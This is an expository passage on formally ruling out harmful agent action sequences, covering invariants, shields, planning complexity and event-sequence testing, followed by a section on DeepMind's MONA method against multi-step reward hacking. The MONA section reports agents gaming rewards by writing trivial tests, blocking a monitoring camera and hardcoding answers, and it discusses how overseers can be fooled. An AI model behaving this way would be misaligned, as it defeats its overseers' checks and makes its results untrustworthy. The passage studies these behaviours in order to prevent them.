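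Doshi and colleagues therefore propose a list of required actions, such as emailing every participant after a change, alongside lists of what to block, what to allow and what the user must confirm. They described the agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and had its analyser search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and harmless rescheduling remained possible. They have not yet tried the rules on a working agent.

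## Ruling out harmful sequences without trying each one

A search up to a fixed length, like the one for the calendar agent, does not show whether longer sequences are harmful. In the storeroom, a designer can rule out harmful sequences of any length with about two dozen checks.

### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every allowed action. No sequence of allowed actions can make it false, because some single action in the sequence would have to turn it from true to false, and no allowed action does that.

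Suppose the designer removes "put down", which leaves "left", "right" and "pick up". The statement to test is "the robot is in cells 1 to 4, and the crate is in cell 1 or carried". It is true at the start. It covers eight states, since there are four robot positions and two crate positions, and trying three actions in each state takes 24 checks.

In 21 of them, the action moves the robot within the first four cells or does nothing. In one, the robot picks up the crate in cell 1, which the statement allows. In the last two, the action is "right" from cell 4, with the crate in cell 1 or in the robot's grip. The door is closed in both cases, because neither the robot nor a resting crate is on the plate. The robot therefore stays out of the storeroom, however many steps it takes.

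The proof needs the half of the statement about the crate. Without it, the statement would be "The robot is in cells 1 to 4", which also covers the state with the robot in cell 4 and the crate on the plate. Taking "right" in that state makes the statement false. The robot can't get into that state without "put down", but a step-by-step check has to include every state the statement allows, whether or not the robot can reach it.

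Removing "put down" also stops the robot from delivering anything. To find a milder restriction, the designer can restore the action and try a looser statement, that the robot is in one of cells 1 to 4 and the crate is either carried or resting in cell 1, 3 or 4. This covers 16 states, so with four actions there are 64 checks. The only one that fails is putting the crate down in cell 2. The designer originally overlooked this step, and checking each state and action reveals it without anyone having to imagine the eight-step route. If the designer blocks "put down" only in cell 2, the statement becomes an invariant.

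An even milder rule lets the crate rest on the plate and blocks only the last step through the open door:

| Restriction | States the robot can still reach | Where it can put the crate down |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "put down" | 8 | Nowhere |
| Block "put down" in cell 2 | 16 | Cells 1, 3 and 4 |
| Block "right" in cell 4 while the crate is on the plate | 20 | Cells 1 to 4 |

All three keep the robot out. But the last one leaves the door standing open, so it depends on the robot never slipping.

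Invariants also work in worlds far too large to search. A quarter turn of a Rubik's cube moves four corners in a cycle and four edges in a cycle. Each cycle amounts to three swaps, so the number of corner swaps and the number of edge swaps are always both odd or both even. Therefore no series of turns can swap just two pieces, whichever of the cube's 43 quintillion positions it starts from.

### Searching states instead of sequences

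Finding a good invariant takes some thought, but if the environment is small enough, a computer can list every reachable state instead. It begins with the starting state, applies every action, records any state it hasn't seen before, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It processes each state once, however many sequences lead there.

In the storeroom, this means trying four actions in each of 21 configurations, which takes 84 steps of calculation, compared with checking 87,381 sequences of up to eight actions. A completed search covers sequences of every length. If it explores nearer states first, it can also find the shortest route to any forbidden state it reaches. Where actions have random results, the search follows every possible result.

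The amount of computation a search needs depends on the number of states. Suppose the storeroom's corridor had a million cells before the door and the robot had no "put down" action. A search would have to visit two million states. Checking the invariant would be no harder than before, because the only risky moment is still at the door, where the robot is too far from the plate to hold it down.

### Shields

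A shield uses this kind of search to restrict an agent while it trains or works. It is an action mask whose purpose is safety, whereas the masks described earlier mainly speeded up learning. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the chance of ending in a forbidden state if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible:

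$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

Here $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest chance any policy can achieve of ending in a forbidden state from $s'$. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action in a state is above the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

With a threshold of zero, this is a classical shield. It allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding the forbidden state afterwards. Each decision concerns only the current state, but the agent stays safe for the whole run because every allowed action leads to a state from which it can continue safely. In the storeroom, the shield blocks only one action in one state, shown in the last row of the table above.

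A shield can hide unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacing works with any learning algorithm, but the agent may wrongly attribute the result to the action it chose instead of the replacement.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each version. In the first grid world, the floor next to a lava pit was slippery. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but slid into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents with a threshold of 1% or 0.1% scored well early on and rarely fell in. In the second, an opponent patrolled the grid. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, while the shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably.

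### When some risk is acceptable

A classical shield can be very restrictive, because it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to disaster. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured the cost on four models with between 15 and 87,000 states. The largest was a drone delivery task. One agent had learned to make deliveries without regard for safety:

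| Shield on the drone | Permitted chance of a forbidden state | Actual chance | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from recorded behaviour | 5% | 5.0% | 25.6% |
| Built from recorded behaviour | 20% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

Calculating the lowest achievable risk in every state took less than a second, even for this model. How much a shield restricts an agent's choices depends heavily on the agent. Another agent, trained to prefer safe choices, reached a forbidden state only 1.6% of the time without a shield, and the classical shield allowed 98.7% of its choices.

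Raising the threshold for each action loosens a shield, but the threshold doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose the crate is on the plate, and each step to the right has a 10% chance of carrying the robot two cells instead of one. In cell 3, "right" has a risk of 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.2 allows it every time, so a robot that walks back and forth between cells 3 and 4 ten times enters the storeroom with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%. In a power-management task with 797 states, Heck and colleagues gave a shield of this type a target of 1%. The agent still reached a forbidden state 47.9% of the time, the same rate as with no shield.

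They also prove that no shield can guarantee a nonzero limit on the chance of disaster and also leave every agent that respects the limit completely free. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe button and a disastrous one, and the permitted chance of disaster is 50%. An agent that would press the disastrous button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would press it in both is not. The shield can't distinguish these agents when one is about to press the disastrous button, because the difference lies in what the agent would have done in the other room. To guarantee the limit, the shield can allow the disastrous button in only one room, chosen in advance, so it will block some agents that are within the limit.

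For the same reason, a shield that learns from experience has to add permissions only between runs, as Heck and colleagues' shield does. If it added them during a run, it could allow the disastrous button in whichever room the agent was in, and the total chance of disaster would be 100%.

### Why there is no fast general check

Searching 87,000 states is easy, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of things that can vary. Thirty true-or-false facts give about a billion states, and 300 give more than any computer could list.

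In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied whether a cleverer method could avoid listing every sequence. He describes a world by a set of true-or-false facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. The storeroom fits this format, with facts such as "the robot is in cell 3" and "the crate is in cell 1". Bylander then asks whether any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. If the goal is a disaster, an answer of "no" proves that the agent's actions cannot lead to it from that start.

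Bylander proved that this question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. The complete problems are the hardest of these. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, but nobody has found one.

The memory requirement is modest. To check whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, a computer can try every state as the halfway point and check each half in the same way. Each level halves the number of steps, so the computer only has to remember about $\log_2 N$ states at once. With 300 facts, that is roughly 300 states of 300 bits each, or 11 kilobytes. But the check can take far too long, because at every level the computer may have to try all $2^{300}$ halfway points.

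Simplifying the actions helps less than one might expect:

| What the actions may do | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Anything | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions and two effects, with all preconditions requiring facts to be true | PSPACE-complete |
| Make facts true but never false | NP-complete |
| Make facts true but never false, and require only that facts are true | Fast |
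| Anything, but with no preconditions | Fast |

Such simple actions are still hard to analyse because together they can simulate the steps of a computer, much as subtraction does in Subleq. Deciding whether a plan exists then amounts to predicting where a program will end up. If actions can never make a fact false, a shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts. Plans are then easy to verify but can still be hard to find, which is roughly what NP-complete means. If actions also never require a fact to be false, taking one can never prevent another, so the computer can apply every action available. The closure calculation for combining capabilities works this way, which is why it is quick.

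According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026), a 2014 proof showed that two preconditions and one effect are enough for PSPACE-completeness, contrary to Bylander's conjecture. The exact difficulty with one precondition and one effect is still unknown. Edelkamp and colleagues looked for the set of such actions that makes the shortest plan as long as possible. That plan has 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six, and the six-fact result took about two weeks of computing to confirm.

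Those two weeks were spent comparing possible designs. With six facts there are 120 possible actions of this kind, and therefore $2^{120}$ possible sets of actions, but each set gives a world with only 64 states, which a computer can search in an instant. Bylander's result has a similar limitation. It means that no known method is fast for every world, but plenty of individual worlds are easy.

### When no method can decide

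A planning problem with a fixed list of facts has a finite number of states, so an exhaustive search would always finish given enough time. If actions can create new objects without limit, the number of states can be infinite and the search may never finish.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented the permissions on a shared computer as a table. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each file, program or user, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. In their example, Sam creates a file called Data, which makes him its owner, and then gives Joe the right to read it.

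The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can leak a right, that is, add it to a cell that lacks it. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, which means no algorithm, however slow, can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting table.

The proof uses access rights to simulate a computer. Each row stands for one square of the computer's memory, and the rights in that row represent the symbol stored in the square. Another right marks the square that the computer is working on. Each command checks for one combination of rights and replaces it with the next, and creating a new row adds another square of memory. The commands leak a particular right only if the computer reaches its final state. Since no method can determine whether an arbitrary program will reach its final state, none can determine whether the right will leak.

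The proof depends on being able to create rows or columns without limit. If no command can create them, the question becomes decidable, though PSPACE-complete. A real computer has a limited disk, so its safety is decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues point out that such limits don't make the decision easy. The question is also decidable if every command performs only one operation. They concede that this isn't very realistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

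Engineers can still prove that a particular system is safe, as the storeroom invariants do for one robot, but they must either find an argument for that system or design it so that an existing method applies. An agent that can create files, accounts and other agents is in the difficult category unless its designer limits what it can create.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, reported two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof about commands with a single operation, which several textbooks had copied. The proof assumed that deleting a right could never contribute to a leak. But suppose a program already has a right, and one command deletes that right while another adds it. At first, adding the right changes nothing. After a deletion, adding it puts the right in a cell that lacks it, which counts as a leak under the paper's definition.

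The other error was in an argument linking leaks in general to leaks involving one particular file. The argument didn't cover cases such as someone destroying the file and creating it again. Tripunitara and Li repaired the single-operation proof and showed that the question about a particular file is undecidable too. The main result needed only a trivial fix, for computers that begin in their final state. They also suggested a more natural definition, based on whether a right can appear anywhere it was absent at the start. Regaining a lost right would then not count as a leak, and the original single-operation proof would be correct.

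### The model and the world

A proof that the robot cannot enter the storeroom applies only to the transition rule that someone wrote down. If that rule contains the designer's original mistake about the plate, even a flawless exhaustive search will find no way into the storeroom, although the robot can get in.

For some software, engineers can generate the model from the environment's code, so that the two match. Pranger and Könighofer do this for their grid worlds. Elsewhere they call building a faithful model "a formidable challenge". Their tool also has to list every state, which restricts it to small environments. The drone results also assume that the shield knows the transition rule exactly.

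When nobody knows the rule, the agent can estimate it from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that builds a shield from a rough estimate, then recalculates both after every 1,000 training episodes. The researchers expected a shield built from the true rule to do better, and used one as a benchmark. Such estimates are weakest for rare events. For example, if no robot has left a crate on the plate, the data can't show that the door will stay open.

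Removing an action also rules out only that action, and the remaining actions may still be able to produce the same effect. Suppose an engineer removes "put down" and later adds "recharge", which works at a socket in cell 2 and makes the robot let go of what it is holding. The robot can now leave the crate on the plate again. The robot arm with the disabled gripper did something similar when it knocked its fingers open against a box. Harrison and colleagues give an example involving permissions, in which a program that isn't allowed to read a file gets its contents through a second program that is.

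An invariant makes this kind of mistake easier to catch, as long as someone repeats the checks after every change. The original invariant covers eight states, so a new action needs only eight checks. "Recharge" fails one of them, when the robot is in cell 2 and holding the crate.

### Testing every order of a few events

Engineers without a reliable model have to test the real system, and they can't test everything. A reasonable compromise is to make sure every small group of events occurs in every possible order. *Testing Event Sequences*, from the US standards institute NIST, supports this approach with failure reports its researchers reviewed, in which the trigger was usually one event happening at some point before another, not necessarily immediately before.

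A sequence covering array is a list of tests with this property. For pairs of events, two tests are enough, one with all the events in any order and one with that order reversed. For groups of three, the tester needs a few more. Suppose the storeroom robot can run four errands:

- **Fetch:** go to the crate and pick it up.
- **Drop:** go to cell 2 and put down anything it is carrying.
- **Walk:** go right as far as possible.
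- **Home:** go to cell 1.

Four errands have 24 possible orders, but these six tests cover every order of any three:

| Test | Errands | Does the robot enter the storeroom? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch, home, drop, walk | Yes |
| 2 | Drop, fetch, walk, home | No |
| 3 | Drop, home, walk, fetch | No |
| 4 | Walk, fetch, drop, home | No |
| 5 | Walk, home, drop, fetch | No |
| 6 | Home, fetch, walk, drop | No |

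The robot gets in whenever it fetches, drops and walks in that order, whether or not it goes home in between. Tests that cover only pairs of errands could miss this. For example, the fourth test and its exact reverse together put every pair of errands in both orders, but the robot stays out in both tests.

The method saves more tests as the number of events grows. Ten events have 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three events, and 72 cover every order of any four. With 80 events, 42 tests cover every order of any three. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the method, proves that the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of events.

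They developed it for a laptop system that people had to connect to five devices by hand. There were eight steps: starting the computer, opening the program, running a scan and connecting each of the five devices. About 7,000 orders of these steps were worth distinguishing. They started with a 12-test array and adjusted it to remove impossible orders, such as scanning before the program was open. The tests revealed several errors that no pair of events could explain.

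The method assumes that each event happens exactly once. The robot's eight-step route includes "right" four times, so an array built from its four primitive actions wouldn't contain it. An array built from the errands could include the route, but a designer who thinks of testing "drop" at the plate has already done much of the work of finding the harmful sequence. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses more recent measures that also track which combinations of input values occur across a series of tests.

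### Estimating how often an agent fails

Testers can also let the agent run normally and count its failures. If it fails with probability $p$ on each run, $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 runs, that is about 5%. So if 3,000 runs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For $n$ runs without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly $3/n$.

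This holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. AISI's security tests would not have met the independence condition, since some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

The limit also applies only to the policy tested, not to everything the environment allows. A storeroom robot that acts at random would probably pass all 3,000 runs, but after more training it might get into the storeroom every time.

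A failure rate of just 0.1% would produce about 1,000 failures in a million runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen often. Testers would need about three billion runs without a failure to establish a rate that low by plain sampling.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. Testers sample from an altered agent that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original agent produces a run $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the altered one with probability $q(x)$, the estimated failure rate is

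$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is a failure}] \, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered storeroom robot picks the next correct action half the time instead of a quarter of the time. It gets in once in $2^8 = 256$ attempts on average. The original robot is 256 times less likely to produce that run, so each entry counts as 1/256. The estimate therefore averages $1/256 \times 1/256 = 1/65{,}536$, the original robot's true rate. A few thousand attempts are enough for a rough figure.

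For language models, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the altered version by steering the model's internal activity towards unsafe answers. With 500 samples, the method can estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time. The method's weakness is that it depends on the choice of alteration. If the altered model seldom fails in the way the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

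Another approach is to extrapolate from ordinary tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a particular unwanted behaviour. Most queries almost never produce it, but a few are much more likely to, and a larger set of queries is more likely to include one of these. They found that the highest probability in a set rises predictably as the set grows. Their forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times larger than those they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

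These methods work only if testers can recognise a failure, but testers needn't know how it will happen. For example, a tester can define the failure as "the robot is in cell 5" without having thought of the crate.

Developers also want realistic examples of a rare failure, so that they know what to prevent. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating them. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. For a one-in-a-billion behaviour, finding the first example that way would take about a billion samples.

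## Training that does not reward long plans

To block a harmful sequence, a designer must know which actions or states to forbid. An alternative is to leave every sequence possible and change the training so that it stops favouring long plans that nobody understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, developed at Google DeepMind. The agent learns only from the score of its current step, but that score includes a guess by an overseer (a person or another model) about how useful the step will be later.

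The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In the paper's definition, this happens when an agent earns a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient. Suppose the storeroom robot's reward function mistakenly gives 1 for entering cell 5. The robot gets this reward only if it both leaves the crate on the plate and walks right, because leaving the crate there earns nothing by itself, and walking right without doing so ends at a closed door.

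MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, which needs no such preparation. For example, a chatbot can get good ratings by agreeing with the user. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacking the harder problem because early steps can tamper with how later ones are judged, or lead to situations no human has seen before.

### Two objectives

In state $s_t$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_t$ that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected afterwards:

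$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right]$$

MONA replaces the sum of future rewards with the overseer's approval of the current step:

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. Without $r^A$, the agent would maximize only the immediate reward, as if its discount factor were 0.

Suppose the storeroom designer wants the crate in cell 4 and gives an approval score of 0.1 to each step that brings the delivery closer. The table compares the scores for actions on the route to the storeroom. The ordinary robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets no approval scores.

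| Situation | Next action on the route | Ordinary training | Immediate reward only | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 0.48 | 0 | 0.1 |
| In cell 1 with the crate on the floor | pick up | 0.59 | 0 | 0.1 |
| In cell 2, carrying the crate | put down | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| In cell 2, crate on the plate | right | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| In cell 4, crate on the plate | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The purely short-sighted robot gets no signal to fetch the crate, but the MONA robot learns to fetch it because the designer approves. At the plate, the MONA robot keeps walking, since carrying the crate further scores 0.1 and putting it down scores nothing. The designer doesn't need to know about the trick with the door to score the actions this way, because putting the crate down in cell 2 looks useless for the delivery.

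As the last row shows, if somebody else has left the crate on the plate and the robot is in cell 4, it will still walk into the storeroom, because that single step has a reward of 1. The robot would learn the whole route if the designer approved of leaving the crate on the plate, perhaps because it looked tidy there, and then approved of walking right.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives, using a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. Training gives an agent an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward counted in training. In ordinary training, such chains run through every later state to every later reward. In MONA, the chains end at the current step's reward and approval, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a later hack. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself,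 for example by making a bad step look good.

The theorem covers only the incentives that this training creates. A model may have picked up other goals earlier and could still pursue them over many steps.

### Why approval must not depend on the outcome

If the overseer waits to see how steps turn out and then approves those that led to high reward, the agent again has an incentive to learn long hacks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when approval equals the future reward an optimal agent would collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the storeroom example, this approval would again give "put down" a score of 0.73.

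Hacking can also occur when approval is linked less directly to the outcome. In one of the paper's experiments, on loan applications, it reappeared when approval was based on how well a frozen model finished the task. A prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome, has a similar weakness, because traders might correctly predict that a step will lead to a high reward without indicating that the reward would be undeserved.

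The safest rule is for the overseer to approve only steps that would help if the overseer took over and finished the job, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. According to the paper, a looser rule is probably right in many cases. Under that rule, the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the agent continues, but doesn't watch what the agent does next.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah answer readers' questions about the method under a blog post also titled *MONA*. For an agent that uses a computer, one reply recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This should let the overseer catch simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong link, without seeing how the whole task ends.

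Scoring each step, known as process supervision, is common in training language model agents, but it often breaks MONA's rule. *TRCA* (2026) describes methods that score a step by playing out the rest of the task many times, or by looking back from a finished attempt. Even when the step scores don't depend on the outcome, ordinary training adds them up, so an early step can be rewarded for making high scores easier to get later.

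*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) has nearly the opposite aim. It works out when step rewards preserve the actions that lead to the best final outcome, and warns that a score based only on the latest information can overlook earlier evidence. Preserving those actions is desirable if the outcome reward is right, but if the highest-scoring outcome is a hack, such step rewards preserve the actions that lead to the hack.

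### Writing tests that are too easy

In the test-writing experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

After the first step, another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. It had no instructions to check whether the tests covered the problem well. After the second step, the program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Both training methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the program's reward back to the test-writing step.

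After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. This passed every test and was eight characters shorter than calling Python's sorting function, a saving worth 0.016 points. The MONA agent called the sorting function.

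Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward used in training, but the MONA agents did better on separate tests that neither had seen. A warning sign had appeared after 300 to 400 steps, when the ordinary agent still wrote reasonable programs but, in one problem about capitalising words, used only single words or empty inputs in its tests. The MONA agent also used whole sentences.

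It isn't obvious why MONA worked here. A trivial test is still correct, so a grader that rewarded only correctness would give it the same score as a thorough one. Daniel Filan raised this in an interview with one of the researchers, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). Lindner thought that the grader probably gave thorough tests higher scores despite its instructions, and said that the team had not tried one that rewarded only correctness.

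Both agents had the same grader, so the grader can't explain the difference between them. But MONA's good result may have depended on the grader's unintended preference, or on the fact that the model already tended to write varied tests before training. MONA removed the reward for making the tests easier, but it may not have added a reward for making them better.

The agents also sometimes found a single-step hack, writing a program that listed each test input with its expected answer. The penalty for long programs discouraged this hack, but MONA would not have discouraged it.

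### Blocking the camera

The gridworld experiment resembles the storeroom. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera monitors the bottom row, and the attempt ends when it detects a box falling in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent receives a reward of 1 for every box, minus 0.01 per step. An agent that pushes a box in front of the camera can get both boxes into the hole. Attempts last at most 50 steps, so the total penalty never exceeds 0.5, and the reward for the second box outweighs the penalty for any detour.

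To produce the approval scores, the researchers trained an expert policy that pushes in only one box. They then scored each step by how much reward this expert could expect afterwards. The agent earned no extra approval for blocking the camera, because that doesn't help the expert.

The experiment varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards the training counts, from 1 to 50. With a horizon of 1, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera from some starting positions and eventually from all of them. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent began to do it only at longer horizons.

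The researchers also added random errors to the approval scores. With large errors, an agent with a very short horizon often failed the task, but intermediate horizons still produced the intended behaviour. Lindner told Filan that these horizons ranged from about 5 to 15 steps. Random errors are a mild test, however, since a real overseer might make the same mistake every time.

In the experiments above, the team calculated the best actions exactly. They then repeated the comparison with PPO, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data DeepMind released. Heath also tried replacing the exact approval scores with scores from a model trained to tell intended behaviour from hacking.

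| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm DeepMind's result using DeepMind's own data, so they don't independently repeat the training. The third comes from Heath's best run, which lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the zero in the third row is weak evidence of safety.

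In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera, then trained it with MONA. The policy unlearned the hack and learned to push in one box. MONA therefore doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

### How short the horizon must be

Lowering the discount factor also makes an agent short-sighted, but later rewards still have some influence, whereas a fixed cutoff excludes all rewards beyond the horizon, however large. With a discount factor of 0.5, the storeroom reward is worth $0.5^7$, about 0.008, at the start. If nothing else earns a reward, a robot that calculates values exactly will still take the eight-step route.

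Even a cutoff shorter than the hack may not be enough, because the designer can reward the first half of the hack for an unrelated reason. A robot that counts seven steps has no incentive at the start to enter the storeroom. But suppose the designer approves of fetching the crate for the delivery. When the robot reaches the plate with the crate, it is only four steps from the storeroom. A robot with a horizon of four would then put the crate down on the plate, because getting in earns a reward of 1, while finishing the delivery earns three approvals worth 0.3.

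Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it much less dangerous than training that actively searches for long hacks. They also show that a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Lindner described an example to Filan in which one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on successive steps, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100.

| Steps counted | First path | Second path | Agent's choice | Total it actually gets |
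|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | First | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Second | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | First | 91 |

Because of cases like this, the researchers found no general guarantee that a shorter horizon is safer. Any such guarantee would need assumptions about the environment, for instance that an agent seldom starts a hack by accident.

Designers also have to decide what counts as one step. If a single step covered all eight storeroom actions, MONA would reward the complete hack. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm, and suggests judging a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. For an agent that runs code, even one tool call may be too long, because a single program can carry out a whole plan.

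### What the method gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. It also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way.

Filan is less sure about that example, because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves, so an agent could become better than its overseer. Filan proposes training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to see how far it can surpass the amateur. The MONA paper proves that if approval comes from an expert's expected future reward, MONA earns at least as much reward as perfect imitation of that expert.

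But people can also approve of bad ideas. Filan raises an objection from a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. The danger is that the overseer correctly predicts an impressive result but doesn't see how the agent will get it. For example, the agent might set up a company or another program to pursue a goal. The overseer could be confident that the company or program will meet the goal without knowing what else it will do. An overseer who saw no benefit in this step wouldn't reward it, and one who understood the whole plan would reject it.

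Lindner replied that such plans might score well under MONA, but that training was much less likely to find them. Lindner also conceded that the team had no general way to design approval that avoids the problem.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes too low, to justify losing performance, and they advised closer monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, because ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it. Lindner pointed out that standard chatbot training is already close to MONA, since people usually rate one response at a time. MONA would change training more for agents that work through many steps.

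Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists short horizons as a possible safety measure, but calls for more experiments on whether they can be competitive. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a way to address deception by agents. Lindner told Filan that the project most lacked a realistic demonstration. When the team began, training language models on tasks with many steps was too difficult, and by the time it became easier, the core researchers had moved on to other work.
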